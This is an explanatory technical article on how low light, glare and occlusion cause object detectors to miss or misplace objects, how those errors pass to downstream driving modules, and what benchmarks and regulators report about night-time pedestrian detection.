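# How Lighting Changes and Occlusion Make Object Detectors Fail, and How the Errors Spread to Other Perception Modules

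## How object detectors work and how their errors are counted

An object detector is a program that finds objects of chosen kinds in an image. It returns a list of rectangular boxes that mark where the objects are. Each box has a class label, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Vehicles, drones, robots and traffic cameras run detectors on live video. Other software can then use the boxes to read the colour of a traffic light, estimate how far away a pedestrian is, follow a car from frame to frame or count the people in a crowd.

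Detectors miss more objects or misplace more boxes when the light changes or when something nearer to the camera hides part of an object (partial occlusion). A downstream module, which takes another component's output as its input, often has little besides those boxes to work with, so the detector's errors pass into its own output. This process, called error propagation, can also affect the detector. If a vehicle's estimate of its own position is wrong, its software may search the wrong part of the image.

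Developers fix the classes in advance, and everything else in the picture counts as background. For example, a detector built for people and dogs should ignore trees, fences and frisbees (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, *What's in the Black Box?*, 2022). Detectors learn from images on which people have marked the correct answers. The standard collection, COCO, has 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images of everyday scenes (Lin, Maire and colleagues, *Microsoft COCO*, 2014). Miller and colleagues warn that such collections do not always capture the conditions a robot meets, such as poor lighting and motion blur.

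### Three families of detector

Modern detectors generally begin with a neural network that turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers describing the visual patterns at each place in the image. Detector families differ in how they get from feature maps to boxes.

Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is the classic design. A small network slides over the feature map and, at each position, starts from nine reference boxes called anchors (three sizes in three shapes). It adjusts the edges of each anchor and gives it an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box holds an object of any class. A typical map has about 2,400 positions, or about 21,600 anchors. Only the best-scoring proposals, 300 per image in the main experiments, go on to the second stage, which assigns each a class and refines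 its box.

Single-stage detectors leave out the proposal step. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, which divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and uses one network to predict two boxes per cell, 98 in all, along with the class probabilities, in a single pass. It ran at 45 images per second. Later single-stage designs predict far more boxes. For a 640-by-480 image, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 proposals from Faster R-CNN and 163,206 candidate anchor boxes from the single-stage RetinaNet, which relies on its classifier to reject the background.

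Transformer detectors start from a fixed number of slots, called queries. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) presented a real-time version, RT-DETR, which fills these slots with the most promising features and refines them layer by layer into boxes and classes. Training pairs each real object with exactly one slot, so the network learns to return one box per object rather than several near-copies.

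Designers have since borrowed ideas across the families. YOLO26, which Jocher, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), has two output branches. One returns at most 300 boxes per image, with one box per object, as a transformer detector does. The other makes 8,400 dense predictions in the older YOLO style and is usually slightly more accurate, but it needs a clean-up step afterwards.

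### Overlap between two boxes

The clean-up step and nearly all scoring of detectors use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes. Evaluators usually count a detector's box as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object's true box.

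How far off may a box be, then? Take a box of the right size, w wide and h high, that sits too far to one side by a fraction s of its width. The shared area is (1 − s)wh. The area covered together is the two boxes' areas less the shared part, 2wh − (1 − s)wh, or (1 + s)wh. Dividing one by the other gives

IoU = (1 − s) / (1 + s).

A shift of one third of the width gives an IoU of exactly 0.5. A box 100 pixels wide and 200 high that is 20 pixels off to the side has s = 0.2 and an IoU of 0.67, so it passes. The same 20-pixel shift on a box 40 pixels wide gives 0.33, and the box fails. Redmon and colleagues noted that a small slip that is harmless in a large box is damaging in a small one, and misplaced boxes were the main source of error in their first system. Slips in two directions also add up quickly. Moving the 100-by-200 box by a fifth of its width and a fifth of its height lowers the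 IoU to 0.47.

Under this rule, a box can count as correct even when a third of the object lies outside it, which matters for downstream modules that use the box.

### From raw output to final boxes

Detectors give each candidate box a confidence score, but its meaning varies between detectors. The original YOLO learned to output the probability that the box held an object multiplied by the box's expected IoU with that object, then multiplied this by the class probability. The second stage of Faster R-CNN scores each region for every class and for background. A score of 0.6 from one model is therefore not comparable with 0.6 from another, and neither necessarily means a 60% chance of being right.

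The first filter is the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. What remains usually still contains several boxes on the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates, one class at a time:

1. Sort the boxes by score and keep the highest.
2. Delete every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, often 0.5.
3. Go to the highest-scoring box still left and repeat until none remain.

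The confidence threshold and the NMS overlap limit both affect measured accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested YOLOv8 on COCO with the confidence threshold at 0.001, and accuracy was 52.1 points at an overlap limit of 0.5, 52.9 at 0.7 and 52.8 at 0.8. With the overlap limit at 0.7, raising the confidence threshold to 0.05 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. RT-DETR and the one-box-per-object branch of YOLO26 don't use NMS.

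NMS relies on two assumptions. The first is that heavily overlapping boxes of the same class mark the same object. This is false when one person stands half behind another, and NMS can then delete the partly hidden person's box. The second is that the best-placed box has the highest score. Miller and colleagues found cases where a more confident but badly placed box displaced a correctly placed one, so the object counted as missed.

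### Recall, precision and mAP50

Recall is the fraction of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the fraction of its boxes that mark a real object. Suppose a street scene contains ten pedestrians and eight boxes remain after filtering, six of them correct. Recall is then 0.6 and precision is 0.75. If a lower threshold adds four more boxes, two of them correct, recall rises to 0.8 and precision falls to 0.67.

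To get a single number that does not depend on one threshold, evaluators sort all boxes from all test images by score and compute both quantities at every possible cut. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, write these as

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / N,

where TP is the number of correct boxes above the cut, FP the number of wrong ones and N the number of real objects of the class. The area under the resulting curve of precision against recall is the average precision, and its mean over all classes is mean average precision, or mAP. The form called mAP50 accepts boxes at an IoU of 0.5 or more. COCO's headline figure is stricter, because it averages the result over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95. On that stricter scale RT-DETR scored between 53.1 and 54.3 in 2023 without extra training data. The largest YOLO26 reaches 57.5 and the largest *RT-DETRv4* (2025) model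 57.0, while the best model in *GTR* (2026), which had additional pre-training, reaches 59.4.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that whoever installs a detector still has to pick one threshold. mAP does not show how many objects the detector misses at that threshold. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) compared all three detector families on drone images. They chose each threshold on clear images and kept it fixed when testing on degraded ones, because a search team has to commit to a threshold before the mission and cannot retune it for weather it has not yet met.

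A fixed detection threshold can miss too many objects when the lighting changes. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested an unmodified YOLOv8 model with a 20% limit on the average share of objects missed. On a large set of driving images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for most planners to use.

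As a remedy, Taylor and colleagues propose weighing false alarms against misses when deciding which boxes to keep. Let λ be the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a given box is real. Keeping the box adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it adds p misses, which the user considers as bad as λp false alarms. The user should therefore keep the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). For example, a user who would accept nine false alarms per avoided miss should keep any box with at least a 10% chance of being real. The rule needs true probabilities, so Taylor and colleagues train a separate model to estimate them from the detector's outputs.

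*Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) separates out the objects for which a detector returns either no box or only one scoring below 0.1, and treats them as impossible to recover by adjusting the threshold later.

### Kinds of error

A detector can go wrong in four basic ways. It can return no accepted box for a real object (a missed detection), return a box where there is no object (a false alarm), give the right box the wrong class, or put the box in the wrong place or at the wrong size. Much current accounting of these errors follows Bolya and colleagues, who extended an older scheme that sorted only the false alarms. They use six types, with a second IoU limit of 0.1 to separate a badly placed box from one that has nothing to do with the object:

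| Type in TIDE | What happened |
|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of 0.5 or more with an object, wrong class |
| Localisation | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Duplicate | Good box on an object that a higher-scoring box has already claimed |
| Background | IoU of 0.1 or less with every object |
| Missed | Unfound object that no classification or localisation error explains |

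The TIDE software measures how much each type of error matters by correcting one type at a time and recording how much mAP rises. It starts from the original output each time, because when corrections accumulate, the types corrected last look more important than they are.

Recall alone does not make these distinctions. If a box reaches an IoU of only 0.4, the box counts as a false alarm and the object as missed, even though the detector did respond to it. Recall can therefore fall because boxes disappeared or because they shifted too far from the object. Vinaykumar and Kamasani separate the two by measuring how far the box moved, using only objects found in both the clear and the degraded image. This let them establish that darkness mainly causes misses.

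The type of an error does not identify its cause. Miller and colleagues traced missed objects through the internal steps of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, counting an object as missed if it had no correct box at a score threshold of 0.3. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO's validation images and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The classifier caused 77.5% of the misses in Faster R-CNN and 94% in RetinaNet, while the component that adjusts the box edges caused 2.5% and 0.1%. Most often, the detector had a well-placed candidate box but the classifier scored it as background. Even the failures that TIDE classifies as localisation errors came mostly from poor scores. The study covers two anchor-based designs, so the proportions may differ for transformers, but it gives a reason to expect that bad conditions will first appear as low scores.

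### The detector inside a larger system

Many driving systems are modular. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists their components as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and contrasts this design with a single network that maps camera images directly to steering. Modular design makes faults easier to trace, but it also limits the information that passes between components. A detector typically passes on only a box and a label for each object, so later modules have little information with which to correct its errors.

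Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the layered design of an open-source driving system, shows the usual order. The modules that matter here connect as follows.

| Module | Takes in | Passes on | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-positioning | Sensor data, map | The vehicle's position and heading | Perception, planner, control |
| Detector | Camera image, sometimes map and vehicle position | Boxes, labels, scores | Recogniser, tracker |
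| Second-stage recogniser | The image inside a box | A detail such as the colour of a traffic light | Planner |
| Tracker | Boxes from successive frames | Objects followed over time | Prediction, then planner |
| Planner | Objects, light colours, vehicle position, map | The path to drive | Control |

Detectors can also receive information from other modules. Autoware can optionally feed tracked objects back into the detection step to fill gaps. An earlier traffic-light design from TIER IV, a company that develops Autoware, gives the detector the map and the vehicle's position as well as the image. The map indicates which part of the image should contain a relevant light, and the detector passes the cropped region of interest to a classifier. In such a system, the detector is downstream of self-positioning.

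"Localisation error" has different meanings in object detection and robotics. In object detection, it means a box error, where the box is on the right object but is shifted or wrongly sized, measured in pixels or IoU. In robotics, it means a position error, which is the error in a vehicle's estimate of its own location, measured in metres. Autoware's "localization error monitor" tracks the uncertainty of the vehicle's estimated position. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* derives the position error bounds needed to determine which lane and road level a vehicle is on. The size of a position error depends heavily on the sensors. Autoware's *Localization component design* gives about 10 centimetres for laser scans matched to a detailed map and about 10 metres for ordinary satellite positioning.

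## Low light: why detections disappear

During an exposure, photons strike each pixel of a camera's sensor and release electrons, and the camera converts the number of electrons into a brightness value. Photographers measure changes in light in stops. Each stop lost halves the light, so losing n stops leaves a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of it. After a loss of 4.47 stops, a pixel collects about 4.5% as many electrons as before.

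### From fewer photons to missing boxes

Photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects S electrons on average will collect a few more in one exposure and a few less in the next, with a typical deviation of √S. This is shot noise. The circuits that read out the pixel add a further error, called read noise, whose typical size r does not depend on the light. Independent errors add as squares, so the signal-to-noise ratio of a single pixel is

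S / √(S + r²).

A pixel that collects 400 electrons with a read noise of 5 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 400/√425, or about 19. If the light drops by 4.47 stops, the pixel collects only 18 electrons and the ratio falls to 18/√43, or about 2.7. Shot noise falls from 20 electrons to about 4, so read noise, which hardly mattered in the bright pixel, is now the larger of the two.

Detectors depend on differences between pixels. Suppose a hiker's jacket reflects 20% less light than the grass behind it. In good light, the grass produces 400 electrons per pixel and the jacket 320, and the gap of 80 is about four times the noise in one pixel. After the 4.47-stop loss, the gap is under 4 electrons and the noise is about 6.5, so single pixels no longer show where the jacket ends. Averaging n pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so over a patch of 100 pixels the gap is about five times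 the noise. Large shapes should therefore remain detectable in dimmer light than fine texture and thin edges, and large objects in dimmer light than small ones.

The early layers of a detection network respond to edges and textures, so noisy, low-contrast pixels produce weaker feature maps. A classifier trained on daylight images then scores the region lower for "person" and higher for background. If the "person" score falls below the confidence threshold, the detector discards the box, even if it is well placed. Most of the misses that Miller and colleagues traced in ordinary images happened the same way.

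Cameras can compensate for darkness by raising the gain or lengthening the exposure, but both can degrade the image. Higher gain brightens the image but amplifies the noise along with the signal. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves, which can be just as damaging. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani blurred 4,000-pixel-wide drone photographs over a length of 36 pixels, the three detectors they tested found between 0.3% and 11% of the people.

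### The collapse in AegisBench

AegisBench, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's test of person detectors for drone searches, simulates nine conditions, including low light. It uses two image sets. HERIDAL has 101 test photographs of wilderness taken from high altitude, showing 337 people. SARD has 862 test frames from lower-flying drones, showing 1,097 people, played by actors posing as injured or lost. The detectors (Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR and YOLOv11) were trained only on clear images, and their confidence thresholds, also set on clear images, were not adjusted for the simulated conditions.

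The software darkens an image by converting the stored pixel values back to approximate light intensities, multiplying them by 0.33, 0.13 or 0.045 (a loss of 1.60, 2.94 or 4.47 stops), shifting the colours slightly towards blue, adding shot and read noise, and converting the result back. Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe the 4.47-stop loss as a dim dusk exposure rather than darkness. The table gives recall.

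| Images | Detector | Clear | −1.60 stops | −2.94 stops | −4.47 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL | Faster R-CNN | 0.745 | 0.451 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
| HERIDAL | RT-DETR | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HERIDAL | YOLOv11 | 0.769 | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SARD | Faster R-CNN | 0.879 | 0.419 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| SARD | RT-DETR | 0.888 | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| SARD | YOLOv11 | 0.891 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

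At the darkest level, none of the detectors found anyone in either set. Even at the mildest level, with about a third of the original light, every detector lost a large part of its recall. By comparison, the same detectors lost at most 11% of their recall on SARD in the heaviest simulated rain.

A score threshold set slightly too high could produce a zero like this by discarding correct boxes. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore also computed mAP50, which covers all thresholds. At a loss of 4.47 stops, mAP50 was 0.010 or less for every detector, so lowering the threshold would have recovered almost nothing.

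At the mildest darkening, 1.60 stops, the detector misses some people because their correct boxes score below the confidence threshold. RT-DETR's mAP50 on SARD was 0.421 at this level. Average precision cannot exceed the highest recall a detector reaches at any threshold, because precision is at most 1. RT-DETR must therefore have had correct boxes on at least 42% of the people, but only 26% passed the threshold. This suggests that as light falls, scores drop first and usable boxes disappear later.

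Random variation in training does not explain the collapse either. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 on SARD three times from different random starting points. Recall after 1.60 stops varied between 0.184 and 0.234, and all three versions found nobody after 4.47 stops. If each person counts as an independent trial, finding none of 1,097 people is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 0.3%, which makes no practical difference to a search team.

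Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tried the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on real night images. They took the 300 darkest images from one test set of VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures, and checked by eye that each showed dusk or night. The detector found 2 of the 759 people. This agrees with the simulation, but the two datasets differ in more than darkness. VisDrone's night scenes show lit city streets, and its pedestrians differ in size and setting from SARD's actors lying in a field. The detector might also do badly on VisDrone's daytime images, and they name a matched daytime test as the first check to add.

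The boxes that YOLOv11 still produced stayed close to their original positions. Across all nine conditions on SARD, its boxes for people it found in both versions of an image had an average IoU of at least 0.78 with its boxes in the clear version, even where it missed nearly everyone else. In low light, the number of people found in both versions fell from 202 to 8 to 0. Those still found were presumably the easiest to see, so their steady boxes are weak evidence of where boxes for the others would have been. An operator might notice a misplaced box, but a frame in which the detector finds no one looks the same as a frame with nobody in it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this a silent failure. Glare, unlike low light, also adds false alarms.

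### A second benchmark with smaller losses

Another simulation gave a much less drastic result. In *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection*, Eje, Kolade and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for potholes and speed bumps, which are a serious problem on unlit Nigerian roads. They trained YOLOv8n, YOLOv12n, RT-DETR and Faster R-CNN on clear images and tested them on images darkened to three levels: dusk, night and severe. Mean brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.462 for the clear images and 0.332, 0.207 and 0.141 for the three darkened levels.

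In Eje and colleagues' tests, all four detectors kept about 97% of their clear-image mAP50 at dusk, 64 to 70% at night, and 28 to 37% at the severe level. AegisBench's middle level, with a mean brightness of 0.153, is slightly brighter than that severe level. Yet on HERIDAL at this middle level, Faster R-CNN kept 22% of its mAP50 and the other two detectors kept none.

The detectors also ranked differently in the two studies. Low light affected Faster R-CNN least in AegisBench. In the road study, it affected Faster R-CNN most and RT-DETR least at the severe level, but at the night level Faster R-CNN was affected slightly less than the others. Input size may have contributed to the AegisBench result. Faster R-CNN shrank HERIDAL's 1,024-pixel tiles to 800 pixels before processing, and the other two detectors did not. Shrinking an image removes some noise because it blends neighbouring pixels.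 Neither study gives a good reason to choose one family of detector over another for night work.

A likely reason the losses differ so much is that the two studies darken images differently. The metric doesn't explain the gap, because the comparison above uses mAP50 for both. AegisBench multiplies the light at every pixel by the same factor, so at its darkest level even pure white falls to 0.24 of full brightness. Eje and colleagues raise each pixel value to a power, which darkens dark areas heavily and bright ones much less. A pixel at 0.9 falls to 0.64 at their severe level and to 0.22 at AegisBench's darkest. An image darkened by their method can therefore keep stronger highlights and edges than an AegisBench image of similar average brightness.

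Eje and colleagues encountered this sensitivity in early trials. When they darkened images with a standard tool that shifts all brightness values, YOLOv8n's mAP50 at dusk was 0.056, compared with 0.855 under the method they adopted. They rejected the first method as unrealistic, probably rightly, but such a large difference between two versions of "dusk" is a reason to be cautious about simulated darkness in general.

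Noise differs as well. In the road study it scales with the brightness of each pixel, as shot noise does, so the darkest areas stay fairly clean. AegisBench adds read noise everywhere. If its noise settings use the same 0-to-1 scale as the pixels, the signal from a mid-grey pixel (stored value 0.5) is about 7 times the read noise at the mildest level, 1.6 times at the middle level and 0.35 times at the darkest. The worked example above had the same loss of light as the darkest level, but a ratio of 2.7. One reason for the gap is that AegisBench nearly triples the read noise between its mildest and darkest levels, whereas a real sensor at fixed settings has about the same read noise in any light. Part of the collapse may therefore come from more noise than a camera would produce at dusk.

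AegisBench's shift towards blue is a less likely cause. The mildest version of the benchmark's simulated firelight tint changes red and blue by about as much in the opposite direction and adds some haze, yet all three detectors still found at least 55% of the people on HERIDAL with it applied. Vinaykumar and Kamasani leave the question open and propose testing the loss of light, the noise and the colour shift separately at the same average brightness.

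Object size could also contribute. Most people in the AegisBench images occupy boxes with an area between 32² and 96² pixels. Eje and colleagues don't give sizes for their objects, but a speed bump across a lane usually fills much more of the picture than a person seen from a drone, and averaging over more pixels reduces the effect of noise. However, the severe level in the road study includes five pixels of motion blur, so darkness alone would presumably have degraded those detectors' performance less.

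Both studies simulate darkness and test detectors that were never trained on dark images. They show that such detectors can fail badly, but they cannot establish how many stops of light loss a given camera and detector will tolerate at a real site.

Real indoor images suggest a loss between the extremes. Antonazzi, Luperto and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Adaptation of Robotic Vision in the Real-World*, sent a robot through the same buildings by day and by night to detect open and closed doors. At night only artificial light was on, and some rooms were entirely dark. In a building with classrooms, detectors tuned on daytime images of that building scored a mean average precision of 85 out of 100 by day and 56 at night. In an office building, detectors tuned the same way scored 84 by day and 61 at night. These are averages over three detector designs. General detectors without this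 tuning scored only 25 in the classroom building and 18 in the office building by day, and their scores hardly changed at night.

The night images came from separate runs, so the drop reflects more than darkness. When Antonazzi and colleagues sent the robot back to the offices a year later, in daylight but along a corridor with awkward views of the doors, the tuned detectors scored 65. Difficult viewpoints lowered their score nearly as much as night had. Still, these results suggest that AegisBench's total collapse is not typical of every dim scene.

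### Training on darkened images

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on dark images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani fine-tuned their three SARD detectors on the original images plus a copy of each, darkened by 1.60 or 2.94 stops. They excluded the 4.47-stop level from training to test whether the benefit would carry over to darker images.

Retraining recovered some of the lost detections. Recall at 4.47 stops rose from zero to 0.121 for Faster R-CNN, 0.059 for RT-DETR and 0.188 for YOLOv11, so some information about the people must survive in images where the original detectors found nobody. YOLOv11's mAP50 at this level was 0.368, about twice its recall. By the same reasoning as before, the retrained model had a correct box on at least 37% of the people, but about half of those boxes scored below the confidence threshold. A lower threshold at night would recover some of these people but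 would also produce more false alarms, possibly many, as with Taylor and colleagues' night thresholds for driving.

The same retraining helped one detector and harmed two in the benchmark's other 24 degraded conditions, such as smoke, dust and rain. Faster R-CNN's recall rose by 0.037 on average, while YOLOv11's fell by 0.019 and RT-DETR's by 0.043. RT-DETR also lost 0.030 on clear images.

Retraining on simulated darkness helped YOLOv11 handle simulated darkness, but the result on real night images was more disappointing. It found 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before retraining. Training on real night images may work better. Antonazzi and colleagues added their real night images to the tuning set for the office building and retested on the difficult daylight corridor. The score rose from 65 to 70 with the largest tuning set and from 48 to 60 with the smallest. Some of the gain may come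 from the larger number of images, but the night images at least did not lower the daylight score.

### Brightening the image first

Software can also brighten a dark image before the detector receives it, which avoids retraining. Eje and colleagues tried a small network called SCI, for Self-Calibrated Illumination. It estimates how much light falls on each part of the scene and divides the image by that estimate. The division brightens dark areas, but it scales signal and noise equally, so each pixel's signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. Any benefit must come from making the image look more like the daylight pictures the detector was trained on.

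The study compared three treatments: leaving images unchanged, brightening every image, and choosing the processing for each image by its measured brightness. The third treatment leaves an image unchanged if its mean brightness is at least 0.40, brightens it moderately if the mean is between 0.20 and 0.40, and removes noise and then brightens it strongly if the mean is below 0.20. Each cell in the table gives mAP50 for the first, second and third treatments, in that order.

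| Detector | Dusk | Night | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 0.861 / 0.722 / 0.847 | 0.612 / 0.679 / 0.657 | 0.324 / 0.387 / 0.338 |
| YOLOv12n | 0.867 / 0.706 / 0.829 | 0.570 / 0.601 / 0.577 | 0.305 / 0.368 / 0.294 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.855 / 0.713 / 0.836 | 0.590 / 0.582 / 0.554 | 0.268 / 0.282 / 0.218 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.755 / 0.523 / 0.687 | 0.548 / 0.442 / 0.407 | 0.215 / 0.208 / 0.163 |

Brightening every image lowered mAP50 at dusk by 16% for RT-DETR and 31% for Faster R-CNN. The detectors already performed well on the original dusk images, and the brightening network only made those images worse. At night, brightening helped RT-DETR and YOLOv12n, made little difference to YOLOv8n and harmed Faster R-CNN.

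Switching recovered 71 to 90% of the dusk loss, and on a separate set of test images three of the detectors came within 0.007 of their untreated dusk scores. But the results in the table don't strongly support this particular switch. Leaving dusk images alone was better still for all four detectors. At the severe level, the switch did worse than plain brightening for all four, and worse than no treatment for all but RT-DETR. The limit of 0.40 seems too high, since typical dusk images, at about 0.33, fall below it and are brightened. For RT-DETR and YOLOv12n, the best policy in these results would be to leave dusk images alone and apply plain brightening to anything darker. Eje and colleagues set the limits from brightness alone and did not tune them on detection results, so tuning could probably improve them.

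Brightening also slows detection. On a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and vehicles, YOLOv8n processed 25.8 images per second without treatment, 18.2 with moderate brightening, and 13.5 with noise removal and strong brightening. The slowest rate, which applies in the darkest conditions, is below the 15 images per second that Eje and colleagues treat as the safe minimum.

### Adding a thermal camera

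If too few photons reach the sensor, no processing can fully replace them. Thermal cameras avoid this problem by recording the infrared radiation that people, animals and engines emit, so they need no outside light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend them for night searches.

Mazhar, Babuška and Kober (2021), in *GEM*, measured the benefit of combining colour and thermal cameras on paired images of Californian streets and highways. Their detector extracts feature maps from each camera separately, then averages them, weighting each camera by its estimated reliability at that moment. For people, bicycles and cars together, mAP50 was 0.395 with colour alone, 0.655 with thermal alone and 0.770 with both. When they added artificial shadows and highlights to the colour images, the combined score fell only to 0.769.

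The comparison is somewhat biased against the colour camera. Annotators marked objects only in the thermal images, and Mazhar and colleagues warped the colour images to match them approximately, so some correct colour detections may have failed the overlap test. The advantage of thermal over colour is therefore probably smaller than these scores suggest, though the gain from 0.655 to 0.770 shows that the colour images still helped.

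The score depends a good deal on how the software combines the two cameras' features. Averaging them without weighting gave 0.747, close to the best result, while stacking them side by side without weighting gave 0.541, worse than the thermal camera alone. Combining the cameras also slows detection. The full system took 106 milliseconds per image pair on a computer with a powerful graphics card. A lighter version took 50 milliseconds but scored 0.663, barely better than thermal alone, and the buyer still has to pay for a second camera.

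### Pedestrian braking at night

Crash rates for cars with automatic emergency braking provide a test of pedestrian detection on public roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crash rates by 27% overall. The effect is negligible on dark roads, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

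In a study published in January 2025, the IIHS drove the 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester towards an adult-sized dummy under several kinds of lighting. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed as on a road worker's clothing. In the institute's earlier night-time tests, the Forester had earned the top rating and the CR-V an "advanced" rating, while the CX-5 had no night rating (Carrier Management, 2025).

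The Honda and the Mazda both hit the dummy with the reflective strips, and the Honda also hit the one in the reflective jacket. The Subaru stopped for most of the dummies, according to Planetizen's *Study* (2025).

Reflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car and makes the wearer brighter, so a shortage of light cannot explain the collisions with the reflective dummies. A plausible explanation is that bright strips in a dark scene look unlike the pedestrians the systems were trained on. If so, the problem is closer to the unfamiliar appearance of a darkened image than to sensor noise. A braking test cannot confirm this, since a car may also fail to stop because a later module dropped the detection or the braking logic waited too long. But the Subaru's performance shows that equipment on sale in 2023 could handle most of these cases.

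US regulators have been trying to make such performance compulsory. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule requiring automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the requirements that November. A court challenge followed, and in February 2025 the court paused the case at the government's request while the Department of Transportation reviewed the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

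On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate, two years longer than the existing deadline. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives low-light performance as one of the reasons. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency finalizes the change, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment.

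Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group also objected that the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving vehicles, which rely on automatic braking too.

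## Glare, shadows and flashing lights

Each pixel of a camera sensor can hold only a limited number of electrons. Once a pixel is full, or saturated, the camera records its maximum value no matter how much more light arrives. Suppose a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons, and in one exposure the light from a white van would release 15,000 per pixel and the light from the hazy sky behind it 20,000. The camera records 10,000 for both, so the van's outline disappears. Darkening the image afterwards can't restore the outline, because the recorded difference between van and sky is exactly zero. Averaging many pixels, which can recover a faint difference from the noise in a dark scene, can't restore it either.

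A shorter exposure would separate the van from the sky, but it would underexpose the darker parts of the scene. With a read noise of 5 electrons, this pixel has a dynamic range of about 2,000 to 1, or 11 stops. A street with a low sun in view and a pedestrian in deep shade can exceed that range, and then no single exposure captures both.

Bright light also affects pixels that are not saturated, because some of it scatters inside the lens and lands elsewhere on the sensor as flare. If a car produces 300 electrons per pixel and the road produces 200, the difference of 100 is about 5.5 times the noise in one pixel. If flare adds 2,000 electrons to both, the difference is still 100, but shot noise increases and the ratio falls to about 2. The car goes from being 50% brighter than the road to only 5% brighter, so the detector receives a washed-out image.

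*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) included both problems in an early catalogue of vehicle camera faults. Ceccarelli and Secci wrote software that imitates the faults in 130 settings, including ten brightness levels from black to almost white, and ran six car detectors on the altered street images. They note that software can easily recognise an entirely white image but can hardly recover the original.

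### Leaving a tunnel

Cameras set their exposure from the brightness of earlier frames, so they adjust late when the light changes suddenly. Suppose a car leaves a tunnel for daylight that is 8 stops brighter, and its camera removes a fifth of the remaining exposure error, measured in stops, with each new frame. The error falls below one stop after 10 frames. At 30 frames per second, that takes a third of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 9 metres. Real cameras adjust at different speeds, so these numbers only illustrate the scale of the delay. The same delay makes the first frames too dark when a car enters a tunnel.

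### How much bright light or shadow changes a detection

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured how strong a disturbance must be before a detector's output changes. They used image-editing software to add seven conditions to 60 dashcam images and 40 COCO images, increasing each condition in steps of 2.5% up to full strength. For each image, they recorded the lowest strength at which the detector changed the object's class or moved its box too far from the one it gave on the clean image. The table gives the average for the four lighting conditions. Higher is better, and 1.000 means the detector never failed.

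| Condition | Faster R-CNN | Detectron2 | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.512 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.202 |
| Brightening | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Sun flare | 0.844 | 0.545 | 0.527 | 0.504 |
| Darkening | 0.988 | 0.885 | 0.905 | 0.886 |

Three of the detectors failed at a brightening of 25% or less but withstood darkening of up to almost 90%. Darkness is still a hazard, given how badly detectors did in AegisBench. The percentages are software settings that Pettersen and Zhu say still need to be calibrated against real conditions, so a 25% brightening and a 25% darkening may not be equally severe.

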